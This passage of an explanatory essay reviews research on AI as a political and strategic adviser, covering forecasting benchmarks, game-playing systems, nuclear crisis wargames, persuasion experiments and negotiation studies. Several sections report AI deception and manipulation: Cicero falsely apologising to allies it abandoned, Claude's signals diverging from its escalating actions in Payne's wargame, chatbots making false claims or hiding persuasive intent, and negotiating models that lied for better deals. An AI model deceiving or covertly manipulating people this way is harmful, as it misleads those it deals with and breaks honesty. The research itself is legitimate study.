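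Good Judgment's most serious objection is that an AI system can score almost as well as the market by copying it. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they were certain of a rate cut, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's was for a time below 90 percent.

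In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how much forecasters add to the market price. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and on their 57 market questions with known results they had a better Brier score than the market, 0.083 against 0.100. Copying market prices is therefore a reason to distrust many of the AI scores, but not a reason to rank the best AI system below the superforecasters.

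Metaculus's results also weaken Good Judgment's case. Good Judgment wrote in July that professional forecasters had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin", but this was out of date by September, when Metaculus published the spring results. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 to replace the old human score, but no results had appeared by early December.

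### What a tie can tell us

AI has caught up with the best human forecasters on questions of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and a tie is consistent with that. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, counts the prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. AI and people would tie if both had reached the limit of how well these questions can be forecast, but they would also tie for a time if AI were still improving and had only just reached the human level. Only results well above the human level would show that the prediction was wrong.

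If AI stays level with people for several years, that would support their view. Alexander expects the trend to give a good idea of the answer within a year and to settle it within two. The change on Metaculus between spring and summer 2026 was too small to be significant, so we can't tell from it whether progress has stopped. The tests may also miss an improvement. Dominus found that half of the market questions on ForecastBench had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. Everyone is already nearly sure of the answers to those, so even a perfect forecaster could gain little on them.

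Alexander has tried to estimate how far above people the best possible AI could be. He uses a rough scale on which professional forecasters score 35, the best human teams 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. He then asks where AI would end up if its final lead over people were as large as some earlier improvement:

- as large as the lead of prediction markets over simple models in Reeves's study, which gives a score of 56
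- as large as the lead of Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, over ordinary superforecasters, which gives 65
- as large as the lead of computers over people in chess, which gives 85

To show what these scores would mean, Alexander imagines an event that will happen but that a good prediction market gives only a 50 percent chance. The three AIs would on average give it 54, 56 and 62 percent. He admits that the arithmetic is rough, and the result depends mostly on the choice of comparisons. He also puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 percent, but even his most generous estimate leaves the best possible forecaster far from certain.

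### Questions nobody has tested

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. In spring 2026, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of the year. Such evidence is relevant to a party with an election a few months away, but there are hardly any test results for questions as distant as which alliance will serve a government best in 2050.

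Such results take a long time to collect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts, about long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 near-term questions, and the superforecasters and experts did equally well. Nobody yet knows which group is better over decades. Researchers can't easily get an answer sooner by testing an AI on past events, because it may have read what happened.

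A strategist also needs conditional forecasts. Party A's chair, for example, needs to know what will happen *if* A drops its promise to cut taxes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

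Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the chair. Parties often drop promises when they are already in trouble, so a forecaster may rightly expect a party that drops one to lose seats, even if dropping it does no harm. To choose well, the chair needs to know what effect the decision itself would have, but nobody can observe the same election with and without the promise. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This lets them check an AI's answers about the effects of a decision, though an AI that does well in the game may still do badly in politics.

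People are clearly not near the limit of how well AI progress can be predicted. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A better forecaster could correct repeated errors in the same direction. Governments and companies that compete over AI care more about this field than about most others. An AI strategist that could foresee AI progress more accurately than anyone else might therefore give the leader a larger advantage there than the election questions suggest.

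### How small edges add up, and when they don't

Slightly better forecasts can add up to a large advantage, as small gains did in the example of 25 separate contests. Suppose advice raises A's chance of success in each decision from 50 to 55 percent. That barely helps in a single decision, but over 100 independent, equally weighted decisions, A has about an 82 percent chance of succeeding in most of them, compared with 46 percent if each decision is a coin toss. Owners of AI forecasters rely on the same effect when they let the forecasters bet on hundreds of prediction markets a week.

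A party's decisions are much less independent than bets on unrelated events, because they tend to rest on the same ideas about what voters want. Suppose the adviser believes that voters care most about prices and bases all 100 decisions on that belief. Each decision has a 60 percent chance of success if the belief is right and a 40 percent chance if it is wrong. The belief has a 75 percent chance of being right, so each decision still succeeds 55 percent of the time overall. But the chance that most of them succeed is now about 73 percent. Making more decisions cannot raise that chance above 75 percent, because a quarter of the time the belief is wrong and most of the decisions tend to fail.

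Stronger correlations reduce A's advantage more. If any two outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the 82 percent falls to about 61 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, it falls back to 55 percent.

Decisions also differ in importance. If calling an early election matters more than everything else A does that year combined, good advice on the other 99 decisions cannot make up for getting that one wrong. Small edges therefore help most when a group makes many separate choices of similar importance, such as which doors to knock on or which local advertisements to buy, and least in the rare decisions that people remember as strategy.

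An adviser can limit the damage from a shared mistake by watching the results. In the example about prices, if only 8 of the first 20 decisions succeed, the chance that the belief is right falls from 75 to about 37 percent, and a sensible adviser will start preparing a different campaign. This helps only if A still has the money and time to change course.

### Keeping options open

A strategist can sometimes do better by waiting than by predicting. Suppose the election will depend on either jobs or crime, and in January nobody can tell which. A campaign built around the right issue wins A four extra seats, while one built around the wrong issue wins none. If the adviser picks the right issue 55 percent of the time and A commits its money in January, A gains an average of 2.2 seats. If A waits until October, when the polls make the answer clear, it gains three seats, one fewer than four because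 of the late start. For committing in January to do as well, the adviser would have to be right 75 percent of the time.

The horizon argument is weaker against this kind of strategy, which replaces one long-range forecast with a series of short-range ones. An AI strategist might be very good at this. It could draft both campaigns in full, work out which contracts A can cancel later, and notice a change in the polls within hours. But B's managers also know how to hold money back, so A gains only from the options they would miss or be too slow to use.

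Some choices have to be made before better information is available. A small party may want an answer to its coalition offer by the next morning. A government that wants a new class of submarine in 2045 has to order it many years earlier, before anyone knows which countries will be its enemies.

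## Outplaying opponents who think back

Unlike the weather, an opponent may change its behavior in response to a forecast. If party B guesses that party A will campaign on crime, it can have an answer ready before A's first speech. How much an AI strategist can gain in such a contest depends partly on how many mistakes the other side makes.

### What an opponent's mistakes are worth

Suppose A and B play rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. B plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. If A always plays paper, it wins 40 percent of the rounds and loses 30 percent, for an average of 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.1. Paper is therefore A's best reply, and B's exploitability is 0.1. If B switches to playing each move a third of the time, its exploitability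 falls to zero because every reply averages 0, so even a superhuman adviser couldn't improve A's average score.

Even the gain of 0.1 is hard to achieve, because A has to notice B's habit first, and a bias this small takes about 200 rounds to distinguish clearly from luck. No campaign manager faces the same rival 200 times, although an AI could look for habits in everything B's managers did in earlier campaigns. Exploiting the habit is also risky for A. A player who always chooses paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who notices can play scissors and win every round. Each round A loses this way cancels its gains from ten earlier rounds.

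Some mistakes hurt a player even if the opponent isn't looking for them. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, and B played it once in ten rounds, an opponent who played rock, paper and scissors equally often would gain an average of 0.1 a round, without knowing anything about B or taking any risk. Missing the deadline to register a candidate is a similar mistake in politics. Experienced parties rarely do anything that foolish, but they may make many smaller mistakes that no human adviser would recognise.

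### From chess to Stratego

Games are the best evidence of how many mistakes experts make without knowing it. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an AI with enough computing power can learn unbeatable play just by playing against itself. Unbeatable play only guarantees that the AI will not lose on average, and how much it wins depends on how often people make mistakes.

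In chess and Go, even the best human players turned out to make mistakes often. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects accounts of the Go match and other games from people who were involved. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo made a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn from a young age to make only on the third or fourth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days without human games. It rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for better ones. Even after experts have studied a game for centuries, there can evidently be a lot of room to play it better.

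Poker added hidden cards and bluffing. In 2017, an AI called Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. It sometimes bet around $10,000 when there was only $100 or $200 to win, and experts agonised for minutes over how to respond, even with very strong hands. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play. Every evening the researchers gave the professionals a list of all the hands Libratus had held that day, but the professionals still lost. The lists gave them little to exploit, because near-unbeatable play does not depend on keeping past hands secret.

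AI took longer to beat the best humans at Stratego, a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. An industrial research effort costing millions of dollars had failed to do it. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained an AI called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars. Over three weeks it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could study its play between games and knew that it would not adapt to his. One former world champion called this a large handicap for the AI.

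AI surpassed the best human players at two other games with hidden information at about the same time. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents a superhuman AI that runs on an ordinary computer and plays Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an AI for an online war game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

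These last scores show how much luck remains when information is hidden. The AI was clearly better than both opponents, yet it lost about a quarter of its games to one and more than a third to the other. Strong Stratego players also have to take risks and choose partly at random, so even a much weaker opponent sometimes wins. A party with a similar edge over its rival would be favoured to win a single election but could easily lose it.

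Opponents also learn from the winner. Go players now study AlphaGo Zero's openings, and researchers found in 2023 that human play had improved. Large bets like Libratus's have become much more common in high-stakes poker. If A's AI finds a better way to campaign, B's managers can watch A use it.

All these systems learned or planned with an exact copy of the rules. The Generals.io simulator can play more than 40 million turns a second on one processor. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to help AI tackle many strategic problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately, but nobody can simulate coalition talks that way. The players in these games also start with equal forces, unlike those in handicap chess or most of politics.

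### Why politics is different

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, win 45, 40 and 15 seats. Any two have a majority and can share out ten ministries. A offers C four and keeps six. B can then offer C five and keep five, which is better for both B and C. A, now left with nothing, can offer B six and keep four. This could go on forever, because whatever the division, some pair of parties can both do better with a different deal.

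So with three players, there may be no unbeatable way to play. This could help or hurt the party with the better adviser. Its rivals have no safe strategy to fall back on, unlike B when it played each move a third of the time, so a skilled negotiator might win more than their mistakes would allow in a two-player game. But B and C can agree to govern together and leave A out, and then A's adviser can only suggest a better offer.

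Politics also offers gains from cooperation. If C cares most about transport and A cares most about taxes, a deal can give each of them what it values most. An adviser who finds such deals helps A even if nobody has made a mistake. Exploitability therefore doesn't limit what advice is worth in politics, although it does when one side can gain only what the other loses.

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. AIs that learned independently ended up betraying each other every time. In 2018, researchers built AIs that took into account how their own moves would change what the opponent learned, and these found tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A later system, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, discovered extortion,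 in which a player makes cooperation the opponent's best reply but keeps the larger share of the gain. This works well against an opponent that simply learns which moves score best, but one that recognises extortion may refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, even if that lowers its own score.

Finally, political opponents can change the rules, unlike opponents in chess. An AI that has found the best election campaign under one spending limit may have to start again if its rivals in parliament vote to change the limit.

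### Cicero at the negotiating table

Diplomacy is a board game with some of these features. Seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate in private, make promises nobody can enforce, and then all move at once. They compete for supply centres, and whoever controls a majority wins.

Self-play alone is not enough to teach an AI to play Diplomacy well with several people. Bakhtin and colleagues report that one system trained this way was superhuman at two-player versions of the game but did badly in games with several people, even when the players did not talk. It had learned to play in a way that did not match human allies' expectations. Self-play had been enough for six-player poker, perhaps because poker players have few chances to cooperate.

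Meta's Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore also learned from people, using more than 125,000 human games. It predicts other players by assuming that they partly follow habit and partly pursue their own interests. For each possible action *a*, it multiplies the probability τ(*a*) that a typical player would choose it by exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to the player and a larger λ gives habit more weight. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

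Suppose people in some position usually attack 20 percent of the time and hold back 80 percent, but attacking is worth one point more. Cicero predicts that they will attack 22 percent of the time if λ is 10, 40 percent if λ is 1, and 93 percent if λ is 0.25. Party A's adviser similarly has to estimate whether B will do what it usually does or what would serve it best.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored 25.8 percent on average, against 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. The games were fast, with five minutes for each round of negotiation.

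Later research suggests that Cicero won mainly through its moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen more games with people. Cicero won nearly all of them, even against top players, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the humans, who could reliably tell that it was an AI. In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played each other, and only three of the seven in each game could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained them about 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Copies of Cicero may respond less to messages than people do, so this is only weak evidence about human opponents. Researchers have since tried Cicero as an adviser to human players.

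Cicero's way of handling allies also had a drawback. It rarely lied about its plans, but it often stopped replying to a player it was about to attack or disappoint. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, it would then apologise for not having seen the message in time. People often forgave this once, but it worked less well when Cicero repeated it with the same player. The league hid usernames during games, so no one could hold a grudge from one game to the next, whereas a small coalition partner would remember such treatment for years.

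Diplodocus, Meta's system for playing Diplomacy without talking, took even greater risks. In one game it moved into Zijlstra's territory, then spent several moves supporting his units, which signaled cooperation. When he lowered his guard, it attacked. As Germany, it built fleets and left its border with France weak, and most French players did not attack. Zijlstra suspects he would do better on average by copying this opening, but he avoids it because he hates the idea of throwing away a good game. Dharna and colleagues point out that such systems aim for the highest average score, while people often care more about avoiding the worst outcome. A party that gets one election every four years may have good reason to prefer the safer plan.

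General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that larger models did better than smaller ones, and that one of them, Kimi-K2, changed its behaviour dramatically when it faced stronger opponents. The main opponents were small language models, so these games do not show how the larger models would do against human experts.

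### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Crisis simulations come closer to what a government would ask an AI strategist to do. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and how far it could trust its rival's signals, forecast the rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne gave them, which ran from −95 to 1,000. The side that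 escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. At nuclear levels, an accident could make an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the rival could not tell it was an accident.

Some scenarios had a deadline, after which the side with more territory won. The others could run for up to 40 turns. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

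| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Claude won the open-ended games partly through deception. While the stakes were low, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, so its rivals learned to trust it. In the middle of the scale, where the nuclear options begin, its actions went further than its signals 70 percent of the time. The other models could see its recent signals and actions, but they did not adapt. GPT-5.2 noticed the mismatch but attributed it to "poor self-calibration" and apparently did not consider that it might be deliberate.

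The models also reasoned about what their rivals believed. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had bluffed about nuclear weapons twice and kept backing down, and used this to push further. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate, missing the rival's move by 85 points on average, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its rivals showed.

In games with a deadline, the same reputation for restraint helped GPT-5.2. In one game against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Claude had judged its rival correctly for most of the game, but the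 approaching deadline changed how GPT-5.2 played.

Strategic skill in these games depended heavily on the setting. A government that chose its adviser based only on the open-ended games would have picked Claude, which would have been the wrong adviser for a crisis with a deadline.

The sample is small, but the reversal is probably not just luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, all six would have been in games with deadlines only about 3 percent of the time. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In some, the models were told that their country or regime might not survive, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

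The scoring also penalised restraint, because territory automatically went to whichever side escalated further. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon and finished almost level, which many governments would consider a good result. When GPT-5.2 played the same way against an aggressive rival, it lost every open-ended game. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was cautious because its training had rewarded answers that human raters approved of, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

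No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear-level action, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time. An adviser that never proposes a concession would be of little use in coalition talks, which are mostly about deciding what to give up.

The models played only each other, so the results cannot show whether any of them would beat a human leader. All three are also well behind the best models of December 2026. Payne ran every game in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out in its study of whether a model shows more restraint in some languages than others.

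### Other crisis simulations

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. Agreement in the second round was therefore about what chance would produce, but this doesn't show that the models chose worse, because nobody measured whose choices were better.

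The models in that study mostly justified their decisions by citing stability and cooperation, and rarely reasoned about how to defeat a rival. The models in Payne's games were far more ruthless, even though two of the study's models came from the same families as his and a third was another version of GPT-5.2. The study's exercises asked for a few choices from a menu, whereas Payne's games had a winner and a loser. A model's style seems to depend heavily on its task.

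Small changes to the instructions can matter as much. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) simplified a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested had been prone to sudden escalation, and had a small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its answers less random cut it by 48 percent. A decision-maker could therefore make an AI strategist more or less aggressive with a sentence or two. The wargame did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so it doesn't show whether the calmer advice was also better.

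In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) considers what might happen when governments on all sides rely on such advice. In July he published the results of small experiments, which he calls anecdotal, in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini responded to one another's moves. The rapid exchanges escalated towards conflict, even with models that were aware of this risk. Mazarr imagines AI strategists trading dozens of moves a day while leaders are afraid to step in, because a government that stops to think might fall behind.

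## Winning people over

A group with little money or force of its own gains power mainly by winning over people who have more, as Cortés did with his local allies. Party A can give orders only to its own staff. It needs votes from the public, money from donors and a deal with a smaller party, and once in office it needs officials who cooperate. A company has to win over investors and customers.

AI could help with this in three ways:

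- It can talk to people itself, for example by exchanging messages with voters.
- It can coach a human speaker, who then has the conversation.
- It can work out whom to approach and what to offer them.

Coaching and choosing targets are forms of advice, while talking to voters is a canvasser's job. But researchers have tested how well AI talks to people far more thoroughly than how well it coaches them, and those tests also provide some evidence of what an AI adviser could add.

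### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

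AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

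The human debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

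Much of AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable factual claims. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it made only about 12, and its effect fell by more than four points. The claims did not have to be true either, since participants who heard more false ones were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

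In these results, the evidence that AI can say more than people is stronger than the evidence that it has a better idea of what to say. The results also don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the limits of AI. That prediction covered persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder than winning part of a £1 bonus.

### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

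The review's search for studies ended in May 2025, five months before Hackenburg's team began its first experiment, so its studies tested older models. Of its 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used anything newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method also differed, since participants in seven of the comparisons read one message and could not reply. The 12 results varied far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the type of conversation and the subject together accounted for most of this variation, but 12 results are too few to separate their effects with any confidence.

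Newer models have since outperformed campaign advertisements too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, note that earlier research in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. In their own experiment in August 2025, talking to an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. But the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. A campaign that has only a minute of a voter's attention might still do better with the video.

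### What a more capable model adds

If larger models were much more persuasive, the leading group could win over voters in a way that nobody else could match. The evidence so far points to a smaller advantage. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment in which 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinion. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

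The researchers also found a cheap way to make a small model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the small model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older version of GPT-4o.

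If party A's model used a hundred times as much computing power in training as B's, it would be about 3.2 points more persuasive on this trend. B could make up most of the difference by tuning its own model, without waiting for A's to spread. The trend comes from models available by May 2025, and a much more capable model might not follow it. But these results don't suggest that a lead in general ability brings an equally large lead in persuasion.

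### Coaching a human speaker

An AI adviser could help the party's members persuade outsiders even if it never spoke to them itself. Hackenburg's team invited the elite debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

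Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more factual claims. They shifted opinion by 9.7 points, the most of any human group, but the improvement was only about one point and could be due to chance. AI at its normal speed still beat them by 4.1 points. They tied with the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

However, champion debaters may have the least to learn from a coach. Party A's four hundred staff would probably do no better than the professional canvassers, who moved opinion by 6.9 points. Even at human speed and length, AI did as well as coached champions, so ordinary canvassers might get close to ten points if they could use its arguments word for word. This is a guess, because Hackenburg and colleagues coached only the debaters.

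AI coaching has had mixed results with ordinary people. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) had 267 people prepare for a workplace negotiation using a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT or a printed handbook. The AI tools were not clearly better than the handbook. People liked being able to rehearse, but often found the AI's guidance wordy and fragmented.

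All of Hackenburg's conversations were in writing, which probably favoured AI. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and most people speak several times faster. The people in these experiments were also strangers, whereas a minister who meets an ally in person can draw on a reputation and perhaps years of acquaintance.

### Getting people to listen

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments, but a party can't usually pay voters to spend 14 minutes with its AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built assistant for eight weeks. Some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally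 into the conversation. Others had an ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month.

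The assistant rarely had a chance to argue its position on basic income. It raised the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The views of those who did encounter it shifted only slightly more. Users also seem to have noticed that the assistant was trying to persuade them, because they rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

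An AI that persuades openly doesn't have to wait for a suitable moment. In an online shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61 percent of people chose a sponsored product after talking to a chatbot that promoted it, compared with about 22 percent when sponsored products appeared in search results. Labelling the products as sponsored and warning people beforehand lowered the figure only to 56 percent. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions lowered it to 41 percent. A party would therefore lose little by saying that its AI was meant to persuade, provided that voters agreed to talk to it.

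Even a very persuasive AI gains few votes if hardly anyone talks to it. Suppose the country has 10 million voters, and one in fifty has a long conversation with A's AI in the week before the election. If the AI changes one in ten of their votes, A gains 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percent of the total, which could decide a few very close districts.

The timing in this example matters because the effects fade. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg's team went back to the people in the debater and canvasser experiments, typically after ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A party can plan around this by saving its conversations for the last few weeks of a campaign, but a government that needs an ally's support for ten years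 can't.

The participants also heard from only one persuader at a time. In an election, B's canvassers would visit the same voters, and a voter who hears 37 claims from A's AI can ask another chatbot about them. If the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, a good rebuttal might undo much of the effect, but these experiments did not include one.

### Choosing whom to approach

Tailoring arguments to each listener seems to help less than many people fear. In the *Science* study, giving models personal information about participants, such as their age, politics and reasons for their views, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites conflicting research on the question. One study found that messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found that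 personalisation made little difference.

Choosing the right people to approach may matter more than changing minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people in Britain to sign real petitions under their own names. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, although the AI changed opinions mainly among those who did not.

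The two goals also called for different methods. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that combined all the others added 23.7. A's adviser should therefore send arguments to undecided voters and work on getting supporters to vote. Campaign managers already know this in general terms, but an AI could add a separate judgement about each of several million people.

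Ministers, investors and party leaders are probably harder to persuade. They usually know the subject, have staff to check what they hear, and stand to lose something if they are wrong. The debater experiments offer slight evidence that knowledge protects people, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A strong interest in the outcome probably protects people more. The leader of a small party is unlikely to give up a ministry because of a good argument, but may do so in exchange for something better.

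### Finding the right offer

With people like these, an adviser's main job is to work out what to offer. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students who had just taken a negotiation course at an elite American business school. They measured how the two sides divided the gain from making a deal instead of walking away. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the gain when they negotiated only the price of a property. In negotiations over a job offer with several terms, the students took 53.8 percent, which was not significantly more than half.

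In matches between AI models, the models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more, and so did those that came across as less trustworthy. The matches were separate, so a bad reputation from one could not hurt a model in later ones, as in Cicero's anonymous league.

A gap between the two sides' AIs can also affect the result. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling goods for 69 of the company's employees, who had $100 each. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger models got better prices and that people with weaker agents did not notice they were losing out. This mismatch is closer to the leader's situation than a contest between equal models. But the trades were small, and a party leader negotiating over ministries would examine the terms much more closely.

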